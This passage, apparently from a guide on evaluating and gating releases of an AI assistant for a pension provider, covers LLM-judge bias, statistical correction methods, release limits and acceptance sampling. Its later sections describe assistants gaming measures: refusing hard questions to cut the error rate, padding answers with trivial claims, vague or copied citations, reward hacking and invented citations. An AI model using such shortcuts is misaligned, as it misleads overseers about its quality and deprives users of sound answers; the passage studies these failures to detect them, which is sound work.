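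*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same judge error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

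The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a low value magnifies any error. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. However, a small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will compare the models correctly. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J could have been chance, the shared correction again wrongly put Gemma clearly behind.

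A judge's overall agreement with people may not reveal this kind of bias. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn lists of facts into sentences, after making some of the facts false. Kimi K3, one of the judges, rated the sentences only 0.05 points less faithful to the false facts than to the true ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratings of the same sentences differed by 0.18 points. Its scores were within one point of the human scores 81% of the time, which might have seemed good enough.

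### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, the provider has people label a random sample of the new version's answers. It then measures how far the judge's flagged rate is from the human rate on that sample, and adjusts the judge's rate on the other answers by the same amount.

Suppose people label 400 of the new version's answers and find 60 faulty ones, or 15%. The judge flags 36 of these and 17 of the 340 sound ones, a total of 53, or 13.25%. It is therefore 1.75 percentage points too low. If the judge also flags 13.25% of another 4,000 answers, the estimate is

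13.25% + (15% − 13.25%) = 15%

The calculation doesn't use the judge's old sensitivity, so the change in writing style doesn't bias the estimate. The human labels in the sample already give an estimate of 15%, and the judge makes it more precise. The gain is small here, with the margin of error falling from 3.5 percentage points with the human labels alone to 3.3 with prediction-powered inference.

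A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable:

estimate = *h* + λ × (*F* − *f*)

Here *h* is the human rate on the labelled sample, *f* is the judge's flagged rate on the same sample, and *F* is its flagged rate on the other answers. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's results. In this example the best value of λ is about 0.55, which reduces the margin to 2.9 percentage points. People would have to label about 575 answers to get the same precision without a judge, so the judge saves about 175 labels.

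Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelled answers are drawn at random from the set being evaluated. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference is biased if the labelled answers come from a set with a different true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

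A release decision needs fresh labels for the candidate's answers anyway, so prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice for the pension provider. It doesn't fully correct for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also prefer text from models in its own family, meaning the same developer's series. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families make 9,312 choices between pairs of answers. The Qwen judge chose Qwen's answers 62% of the time, counting ties as half, but this alone is not evidence of bias because Qwen's answers were also the most popular overall.

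Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same family's answers. The other three judges chose Qwen's answers 54% of the time, about eight points less than the Qwen judge did. The Yi judge chose Yi's answers 50% of the time and the others did so 42% of the time, so its bias was about as large as the Qwen judge's, even though it did not favour Yi overall. Across the four families, judges' preference for their own family ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, and controlling for this removed 61% of the preference. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the winner in 55% of pairs.

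*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own medical answers. Some of the reported preference may arise because judges are bad at marking questions they can't answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaced judges' own wrong answers with wrong answers from other models and found that uncertainty about the question accounted for part of the preference.

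Awuni and colleagues used older models, and the pension provider's judge marks answers one at a time instead of choosing between two, so the size of the effect may differ. The risk is greatest when the candidate uses a model from the judge's own family and the current assistant does not. The provider could add a judge from a third family, but it should still compare each judge with human labels on both versions.

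### Revalidating after a change

Switching to a newer judge can change the results even if the assistant stays the same. *SpatialChain* (2026) measured how often models answering questions about images gave a right answer that their reasoning did not support. When GPT-5.6 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the rate rose from 22% to 47% for one Qwen model and from 25% to 37% for GPT-5.4. The overall ranking changed little, but GPT-5.4 moved from third place to first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked two places lower when it judged itself than when GPT-5.6 judged it, which suggests that the changes were not simply due to judges favoring models from their own family.

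Two judges can also give similar average scores while disagreeing about individual answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of whether 220 answers were faithful to their documents. Their average scores were similar, but the kappa between them was only 0.35.

Zeloni and colleagues treat a validation as applying only to the exact combination of model, rubric and threshold tested, so changing the model means validating again. Because the company hosting a judge may update it without notice, the provider should run the judge on the same labelled answers before each release and check whether its verdicts have changed.

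A provider that has kept its old answers and their human labels can test a new judge without collecting new labels. It can run the judge on the old answers to measure sensitivity and specificity, then use the same judge to mark both the current version and the candidate.

Anyone who adjusts the rubric to match the human labels needs a second labelled set for the final check. Kochelka and colleagues refined their rubric with DeepSeek V4 Pro on 540 labelled examples. The model's weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, reached 0.56 on those examples but was 0.35 on 108 held-back examples. With the same rubric, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.78 on the first set and 0.76 on the second.

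## Setting limits and deciding on a release

Of the 400 answers from the pension provider's candidate version, 48 contain a hallucination and six contain a critical error. To judge whether that is good enough, the provider should set a limit before anyone sees the results. It also needs a rule that allows for chance, since another 400 questions might have produced three critical errors or nine.

### Where a limit can come from

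The simplest limit is that the candidate must not be worse than the version in use, or not by more than a small margin. Maiorano also based a limit on earlier versions, requiring evidence in 80% of the answers that needed it after earlier runs had reached 88% to 95%. However, small losses add up. If the margin is 3 percentage points and each of five releases is 2 points worse than the one before, every release passes and the last is 10 points worse than the original. A provider that uses a relative limit therefore needs a fixed one as well.

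The provider could also give the test questions to its telephone staff and have experts grade their replies on the same scale. If the staff made a critical error in 0.8% of replies, an assistant with the same rate might still do more harm. One employee's misunderstanding affects only the members who reach that employee, while the assistant can give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks. A written test may also understate how well staff do, because on a call they can ask the member a clarifying question before answering.

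Another approach starts from the number of harmful answers the organisation would tolerate. In the example, the provider sets its limit at 0.5% of answers with a critical error. At 10,000 answers a day, this allows 50 critical errors a day. Many members won't act on a wrong answer, but if one in 50 did, a member would lose money or a right every day. Managers who would accept no more than five critical errors a day need a limit of 0.05%.

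Laws rarely set a numerical limit for accuracy. The European Union's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives no figure, but it requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the acknowledged state of the art.

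These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by then falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An assistant that explains pension rules would probably not count as high-risk. If a system is high-risk, its declared accuracy becomes the minimum for the release gate, because releasing a less accurate version would make the instructions for use false.

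A contract that sets a limit on the hallucination rate must also state whether the rate is per claim or per answer, how many questions the test contains and who grades the answers. The candidate would meet a 5% limit per claim but exceed the same limit per answer.

### What 400 answers can show

Six critical errors in 400 answers is a rate of 1.5%. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side:

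1.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.015 × 0.985 / 400) = 1.5% ± 1.2%

This interval runs from 0.3% to 2.7%, so it includes the limit of 0.5%, but the formula works badly when errors are rare. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead. Its lower end is the true error rate that would give a 2.5% chance of six or more critical errors, and its upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of six or fewer. It runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%. The limit is below this range, so the candidate fails.

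Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the usual formula, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which here runs from 0.7% to 3.2%, or a simple Bayesian one, and consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary. In their full title, they warn against the usual formula for tests with "fewer than a few hundred" questions. The provider has 400, but with only six critical errors it should still avoid the formula.

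If a test finds no critical errors at all, the usual interval shrinks to nothing, as if the assistant were certain never to make one. The exact calculation is short. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 400 answers without a critical error is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.75%, so a clean test of 400 shows only that the rate is below about 0.75%. To show that it is below 0.5%, the provider needs *n* clean answers, where

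0.995ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = log 0.05 / log 0.995 ≈ 600

If one critical error turns up, the provider needs about 950 answers to show the same thing, and if two turn up, it needs about 1,260. For the stricter limit of 0.05%, it would need about 6,000 answers with no critical errors.

The provider must therefore decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. It could fail a version only if there is strong evidence that its critical error rate is above 0.5%, meaning a result that a version exactly at the limit would produce less than 5% of the time. In a test of 400 answers, a version would then fail only if it made at least six critical errors, and a version with a true rate of 1% would pass 79% of the time. Or the provider could pass a version only if there is equally strong evidence that its rate is below 0.5%, but then no version could pass a test of 400 answers, even with no critical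 errors. The pension provider's candidate fails under either rule.

If an LLM judge counts the errors, the limit also has to allow for the judge's mistakes, as the method in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does.

### Claims within the same answer

These calculations assume that one result doesn't affect the chance of another. This is roughly true of answers to unrelated questions, but not of claims within one answer, because a single outdated document can lead to several false claims. The 60 hallucinations in the provider's test occur in 48 answers. Suppose that 39 of these answers contain one hallucination, six contain two and three contain three, and that every answer has five claims. If the provider treated the 2,000 claims as independent, the standard error of the 3.0% rate would be

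√(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000) = 0.38 percentage points

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error instead. With *h* as the number of hallucinations in an answer and 0.15 as the average, it is

√(sum of (*h* − 0.15)² over all 400 answers) / 2,000 = √81 / 2,000 = 0.45 percentage points

The difference is small here because most faulty answers contain only one hallucination. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The provider would have the same problem if it tested 100 questions in four wordings each and counted them as 400 separate questions. Such mistakes may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, in which case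 the true ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories face a similar decision when they accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting a sample. NIST, the American standards institute, describes this method, called acceptance sampling, in the handbook section *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* In the simplest plan, an inspector examines *n* randomly chosen items and rejects the batch if more than *c* are defective.

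The pension provider might allow two critical errors in 400 answers, since 2/400 is exactly 0.5%. A version with a true rate of *p* passes if it makes zero, one or two critical errors, which has a probability of

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰ + 400*p*(1 − *p*)³⁹⁹ + 79,800*p*²(1 − *p*)³⁹⁸

where 79,800 is the number of ways to choose two answers from 400. A plot of this probability against *p* is the rule's operating characteristic curve. The table gives points on the curve for this rule and two others.

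| True rate of critical errors | At most 2 in 400 | None in 600 | At most 3 in 1,550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.25% | 92% | 22% | 46% |
| 0.5% | 68% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 24% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.5% | 6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

If the provider allows two errors in 400 answers, a version with twice the permitted error rate has nearly a one in four chance of passing, even though two in 400 equals the limit. Requiring 600 answers with no errors protects members much better, but it would also reject almost half of the versions with an error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit. Industrial engineers call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. With a fixed number of answers, the provider can reduce one risk only by increasing the other.

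A larger test can reduce both. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* describes two methods. One is to look the plan up in published tables, such as the American military's, and the other is to choose two points on the curve and solve for *n* and *c*. The last column of the table comes from the second method. The provider wanted a version at 0.5% to pass no more than 5% of the time and a version at 0.1% to pass at least 90% of the time, and the smallest plan that does this needs about 1,550 answers.

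Reviewers don't always have to read all 1,550 answers. They can stop at the fourth critical error, because the version has already failed. For a version with a true critical error rate of 1.5%, this would happen after about 270 answers on average.

Stopping early to accept a version is riskier. Suppose the provider passes any version whose first 600 answers contain no critical errors, and otherwise continues to 1,550 answers and allows up to three. A version with a critical error rate of exactly 0.5% would then pass 8% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass. Staged plans are legitimate, and NIST describes several, but the provider must calculate the risk for the whole plan before starting.

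*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes stopping the test once the estimate is precise enough for its purpose, whether the result is good or bad. This suits an organisation that wants to know a rate, such as the share of answers with any hallucination, but doesn't know beforehand how many questions it will need. The questions must be in random order. If they were sorted by topic, the first 300 might all be requests for forms. Inspect, a widely used open-source program for running such tests, can shuffle the questions but doesn't do so by default.

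### Repeated attempts

A team whose version fails will usually change something and try again. Suppose the changes make no real difference, and the true rate stays at 1%. Under the rule that allows two critical errors in 400, each attempt has a 24% chance of passing. Over three attempts, each with fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.24)³ = 56%

If a team may make three attempts, the provider could allow for this by permitting only one critical error in each. The version with a 1% error rate would then have a 25% chance of being promoted, about the same as with a single attempt under the original rule. But a good version, with a rate of 0.25%, would pass each attempt only 74% of the time instead of 92%. Whatever rule the provider chooses, it should count every attempt, including informal runs not intended as release tests.

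Reusing the same questions for every attempt also inflates the score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. They also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. The final score on the fixed set was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than on these separate questions when the fixed set had 16 questions, and still 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

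In a related set of runs, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first were real improvements. Engineers may well propose better changes than small Qwen models did, but keeping the changes that score best introduces the same bias. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate of the gain could still be wrong by about 6 points. The provider's release test should therefore use far more than 64 questions, with a fresh set for each attempt.

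### Comparing the candidate with the version in use

Suppose the version in use answered the same 400 questions, and reviewers found hallucinations in 60 of its answers. They found hallucinations in 48 of the candidate's answers, which looks like an improvement of 3 percentage points.

| | Candidate: faulty | Candidate: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version in use: faulty | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Version in use: sound | 8 | 332 | 340 |
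| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

If the provider compared only the two totals, as if each version had answered different questions, the margin of error would be 4.7 points and the improvement could easily be chance. But both versions failed on 40 of the same questions, evidently because these are hard. A paired comparison looks only at the 28 questions where the results differ. Its standard error is

√(20 + 8 − 12²/400) / 400 = 1.3 percentage points

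The 95% interval for the improvement then runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, which excludes zero. The provider gets this extra precision without reading more answers, and Miller recommends the paired calculation wherever possible.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, with a 5% risk of a false positive, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / δ²

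where *v* is the variance of the difference between the two versions' scores on a question. In Miller's own example, *v* is 1/9 and detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. In the pension provider's test, *v* is 0.069, so about 600 would be enough.

Comparing versions on critical errors requires a much larger test. If the versions differ on 1.5% of questions and the true difference is half a percentage point, the formula gives about 4,700 questions. Few providers could have people read that many answers twice. Comparing versions is therefore useful for the overall hallucination rate, but a fixed limit is more practical for critical errors.

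### Several limits or one total

Besides critical errors, the provider might set limits for major errors, citation precision, citation recall and abstentions. If a good version has a 90% chance of passing each of the five tests and the results are independent, its chance of passing them all is only

0.9⁵ = 59%

The release gate would hold back two in five good versions. It will hold back fewer if the measures tend to rise and fall together, and if they were perfectly correlated, a good version's chance of passing would stay at 90%.

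*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) examines how Spotify decides whether to release a change after testing it on randomly chosen users. Statisticians usually demand stronger evidence from each test when they run several, because each one is another chance of a false positive. The paper shows that stronger evidence isn't necessary when a change has to pass every test. A version that exceeds one limit still has to pass the test for that limit, so extra tests can't make its release more likely.

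Adding tests does increase the risk of rejecting a good change. If a good change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has less than an 11% chance of passing all ten. Schultzberg and colleagues propose dividing the acceptable risk among the tests. If the pension provider wants a good version to have at least a 90% chance of passing all five tests, that version should have at most a 2% chance of failing each one. This would take roughly 60% more questions than allowing a 10% chance of failure on each test.

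Spotify's rule also gives the measures different roles. The company releases a change only if at least one measure it hoped to improve has clearly improved, and the measures it wants to protect have clearly not fallen by more than a set margin. In addition, no measure may have clearly worsened, and checks on the experiment itself must find no fault. A protected measure can clearly worsen and still be within its margin. For example, if a large test showed a clear loss of 0.2 points and the margin was 0.5, Spotify would not release the change.

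A weighted total is easy to explain to managers, and it avoids the false alarms because it needs only one test. But, as with a total of penalty points, gains on other measures can hide a dangerous loss. Maiorano's gate, which has five limits, rejected two versions outright in 38 runs. It would have promoted both without the limit for evidence.

A sensible compromise for the pension provider is to let only a few measures block a release, starting with critical errors, and to report the others to the person who decides. A measure shouldn't block a release if failing it would never change the decision.

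### AGO's decision rule

In AGO, the gate that Zeloni and colleagues describe, an organisation assigns each check to one of three modes: observe, review or block. A failed check in observe mode appears in the report but does not affect the decision. The gate then gives every test case one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When a case receives it | Effect on the whole version |
|---|---|---|
| Block | It fails a check in block mode or on a fixed safety list | One such case blocks the version |
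| Manual review | It fails a check in review mode | One such case sends the version to manual review, unless another case blocks it |
| Not evaluable | There are no results for it | The same as manual review, unless every case is not evaluable |
| Promote | None of the above applies | The gate promotes the version only if every case has this outcome |

The fixed safety list includes leaks of personal data and answers based on the wrong version of a document. These failures block a release even if someone has put the check in observe mode by mistake.

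AGO also compares the candidate with the version in use by estimating a regression probability:

ρ = P(*p*B < *p*A − δ)

Here *p*A is the true pass rate of the version in use, *p*B is the candidate's, and δ is the smallest loss that matters, normally 3 percentage points. Because the test only estimates the two rates, AGO represents the plausible values of each with a beta distribution, whose parameters after *k* passes in *n* cases are 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. It then draws many pairs of values and counts how often the candidate's rate is lower by more than δ. When the cases come from several groups, it does this for each group and combines the results.

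Suppose the version in use passes 170 of 200 cases and the candidate passes 162. The candidate is 4 percentage points worse, and ρ is about 0.60. By default, AGO blocks a version if ρ is at least 0.8 and sends it to manual review if ρ is at least 0.5, so this candidate would go to manual review. The pension provider's candidate, with 352 sound answers against 340, has a ρ below 0.01. It would pass this comparison despite its six critical errors, so critical errors need a separate limit.

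Zeloni and colleagues tested the comparison on simulated data. The version in use passed 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the group, and the candidate's true pass rate was 5 points lower, the same or 5 points higher. They ran each scenario 1,000 times for each test size. They used a stricter setting that sends a version to manual review when ρ reaches 0.4. They also tested a naive rule that promoted any candidate whose measured pass rate was no more than 3 points lower than that of the version in use.

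| Cases per run | Worse versions promoted, naive rule | Worse versions promoted, AGO | Unchanged versions held back, AGO | Better versions promoted, AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 48.6% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 39.3% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 30.0% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 99.4% |

Even with 200 cases per run, AGO promoted more than one in five of the versions that were truly 5 points worse. It also held back 23.8% of unchanged versions, compared with 17.9% under the naive rule.

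AGO's advantage over the naive rule comes from its stricter threshold, as Zeloni and colleagues acknowledge. With the default threshold of 0.5, AGO promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse versions, no better than the naive rule. By a rough calculation, a naive rule with a margin of 2 points instead of 3 would also have promoted just over 20% of them at 200 cases. Calculating a probability shows the uncertainty but adds no information about the candidate.

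The thresholds are lenient, since at 0.4 AGO can promote a version that has a 39% chance of being materially worse. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch more bad versions, but with 200 cases it would also hold back nearly two thirds of unchanged versions. It would be better to get more evidence, either from a larger test or from pairing the results. AGO treats the two runs as independent even when both versions answer the same questions, and Zeloni and colleagues list a paired comparison as future work. They defend the current method as cautious because it overstates the uncertainty and leads to more manual reviews. But greater uncertainty also moves ρ towards the middle, which can turn a block into a manual review.

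The simulation covers only this statistical comparison. Taken literally, AGO's other rules would require manual review of nearly every one of these versions, because a single failed case triggers a review and about 27 of the 200 cases fail even for the version in use. In practice, the release decision therefore depends heavily on the reviewers.

### Overriding the gate

A gate can be wrong about a particular version, so someone must have the authority to overrule it. In Zeloni and colleagues' system, consultants review every case that the gate does not promote, and people make the final decision. The pension provider should not give this authority to the team that built the candidate, because that team has a deadline to meet. It would do better to require approval from two people, one responsible for the service and one who answers for harm to members, such as the head of compliance. One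 person with a good reason should be enough to hold back a version that has passed.

Some overrides are reasonable. For example, if the version in use quotes an old tax rate, members would be better off with a candidate that corrects it, even if that candidate misses the limit for citation recall by one point. Nobody should override an outcome of "not evaluable", because there are no results to weigh against the benefit.

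The six critical errors present a harder choice. If the version in use had made ten on the same questions, blocking the candidate would leave members with an assistant that is probably worse. But making fewer errors doesn't make the candidate safe, and the version in use would have failed the test too. The provider could limit what either version may answer. If all six errors concerned transfers, it could send those questions to its staff and let the assistant handle the rest.

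Excluding transfers would create a new version, which needs its own test. If 50 of the 400 questions were about transfers, the other 350 answers would contain no critical errors, but that would show only that the rate is below about 0.85%, and the limit is 0.5%. Even 0.85% is too favourable, because the provider chose which topic to exclude after seeing where the errors were. The provider needs about 600 new questions on the remaining topics, all answered without a critical error.

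Anyone who overrides the gate should sign a record that another person could use to check the decision later. AGO saves an exact copy of the test cases and settings for each run, together with the reasons for every failure and any gaps in the evidence. The provider's record should also contain:

- the rule as it stood before the test, and the number of earlier attempts
- the results with their intervals, including the number of critical errors
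- the reason for the override and the harm that the signatories expect to accept
- the date on which the override expires, and the result that would make the provider withdraw the version sooner

Without an expiry date, a temporary exception can become the new standard, especially if the next candidate only has to match the version in use. Frequent overrides suggest that a limit is too strict or that the measure behind it is unreliable. The provider can then change the limit, but only for versions it has not yet tested.

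## When the measures mislead the decision

Suppose engineers revise the pension provider's assistant and the new version meets every limit. The provider can conclude that this version is fit for members to use only if the four statements in the first column are true.

| What must be true | How it could fail | How the provider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The measure captures the intended quality | Reviewers count false claims, but missing warnings do more harm | Specialists judge whole answers without seeing the scores |
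| The test resembles real use | The test asks clear single questions, but members ask vague ones in long conversations | Reviewers mark a random sample of real conversations in the same way |
| The score keeps its meaning when engineers try to improve it | The assistant refuses anything difficult | A companion measure gets worse when engineers take the shortcut |
| The score predicts harm in use | Versions with good scores cost members as much as versions with bad ones | Staff compare test results with losses after release |

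Testing 4,000 questions instead of 400 would narrow the intervals around the results, but it wouldn't correct any of these faults.

### Construct and predictive validity

Construct validity is how well a score supports a claim about the quality that evaluators want to measure. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts later results, in this case harm to members.

A measure can predict complaints without measuring accuracy. Answer length might predict them fairly well, because long answers offer more chances for error. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple signals such as answer length could match complex programs for detecting hallucinations. But if the provider set a limit on length, engineers could meet it by shortening every answer, and length would stop predicting complaints.

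*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of construct validity in this field. It began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 articles that introduced a benchmark and recorded how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it was meant to measure.

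| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned qualities whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness. These figures describe what the articles reported, so they don't show how many of the benchmarks are invalid. They are also approximate, because one expert did the main review of most articles, and on the 46 that two experts reviewed, chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52. The review left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

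Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, generally valid for measuring performance on school maths, but they want more clarity when people treat the score as evidence of logical reasoning. Similarly, the provider's test can support the claim that the assistant gives sound answers to 88% of questions like those in the test. It is much weaker evidence that the assistant can be trusted with anything a member might ask.

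Specialists can help most before the test begins. Norman and colleagues developed 64 questions on medicine and political procedures. They wrote the medical questions from public sources, and a physician supplied the diagnoses. They concluded "the hard way" that hallucination measures lack validity unless experts take part from the start. The provider should therefore ask pension specialists which questions matter and also have them mark the answers.

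### What else can move a score

One way to test construct validity is to check whether different measures of the same quality agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two benchmarks tended to rank the models similarly if they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or an LLM judge. Sharing a format had about twice as much effect as claiming to measure the same thing.

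Model rankings on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, were closer to those on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

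The provider could have a similar problem if one LLM judge marks both hallucinations and citations. The two scores might rise together because the judge favors the new version's style. Human labels for both measures on a sample of answers would show whether the improvement is real.

Automatic scores can also change with wording that has nothing to do with accuracy. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries. This raised the scores from four of the six programs they tested by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting real errors did. In one hand-picked case, adding a sentence that asserted the summary matched the document raised a score from 0.33 to 0.76.

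GPT-4o mini, which scored the summaries from a written instruction, was much harder to fool. But it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the document. When a document contradicted well-known facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary documents. An unusual pension scheme rule could cause the same mistake, so the provider should include such rules when it validates a judge.

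### Passing without improving

Engineers can exploit a weak measure without meaning to. If they try many changes and keep those that raise the score, they will keep some that raise it without making the answers better. This can happen even if no test questions have leaked.

Suppose the revised assistant refuses 80 of the 400 questions, including 30 that it would have got wrong.

| | Before | After |
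|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 400 | 320 |
| Faulty answers | 48 | 18 |
| Faulty, as a share of answers given | 12% | 5.6% |
| Sound answers | 352 | 302 |
| Sound, as a share of all questions | 88% | 75.5% |

The rate of faulty answers has halved, although the assistant has no more information about pensions than before and 50 members would lose a good answer. Also reporting the share of all questions that receive a sound answer exposes the problem. Dividing the number of faulty answers by all 400 questions doesn't, because the faulty share then falls even further, to 4.5%.

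Refusing may still be the right choice. Random refusals would have removed about ten faulty answers and left the rate at 12%, so this assistant's refusals are better than chance at picking out the questions it would get wrong. Members lose five sound answers for every three faulty ones they avoid, which is worthwhile only if the harm from a faulty answer is more than 5/3 of the benefit from a sound one. The provider should weigh this trade-off explicitly, because a gate based only on the faulty rate ignores the sound answers lost.

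Refusal rates differ between real products too. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of queries while its competitors answered almost all, which made the products hard to compare. Developers of safety tests have already introduced companion measures for this reason. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which count refusals of harmless requests.

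An assistant can also pass by padding its answers. Adding 1,000 trivial true claims lowers the rate per claim from 60 in 2,000 (3%) to 60 in 3,000 (2%) without correcting any errors. The share of faulty answers stays at 12%, so reporting it beside the rate per claim exposes the padding. *Core* (2024) proposes fixing the measure itself by counting only claims that are informative and not repeated.

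In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when developers train a model on such a measure. They trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using rewards for different qualities, and tested each version on six sets of questions. GPT-4o then chose between each version's answers and the original's.

| Qualities rewarded | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
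|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding the model for precision and detail produced the highest share of supported claims but the least popular answers. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

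The training cut unsupported claims per answer by more than half. Rewarding relevance kept most of that gain and made the answers more popular than the original model's, but the problem returned when detail received more weight. A companion measure can therefore fail if it is only a small part of a total, and the provider would do better to set a separate limit for it. No humans checked the answers in the study, so the last column depends on GPT-4o's judgments.

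### Shortcuts for citations and agreement

Citation scores rise if the assistant adds easy claims and cites them. For example, adding "Your pension provides an income in retirement" with a link to the guide improves both precision and recall. Scores can also rise if the assistant makes its claims vaguer, because almost any page about retirement supports "You will need to give notice", while only the right page supports "You must give three months' notice". The companion measure here is the share of required facts, from the list experts wrote before the test, that the assistant both states and cites correctly.

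A system can also get its citations right by copying from its sources. When Liu and colleagues asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was largely irrelevant.

A careless check can favor models that invent more citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a simple program to choose between answers using only surface features of their citations. It chose answers from models with further training after the initial stage 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Those models also invented far more citations when asked for sources. Naboulsi considers it possible but unproven that rewarding such features causes models to invent citations, since they may just be following the instruction to cite something.

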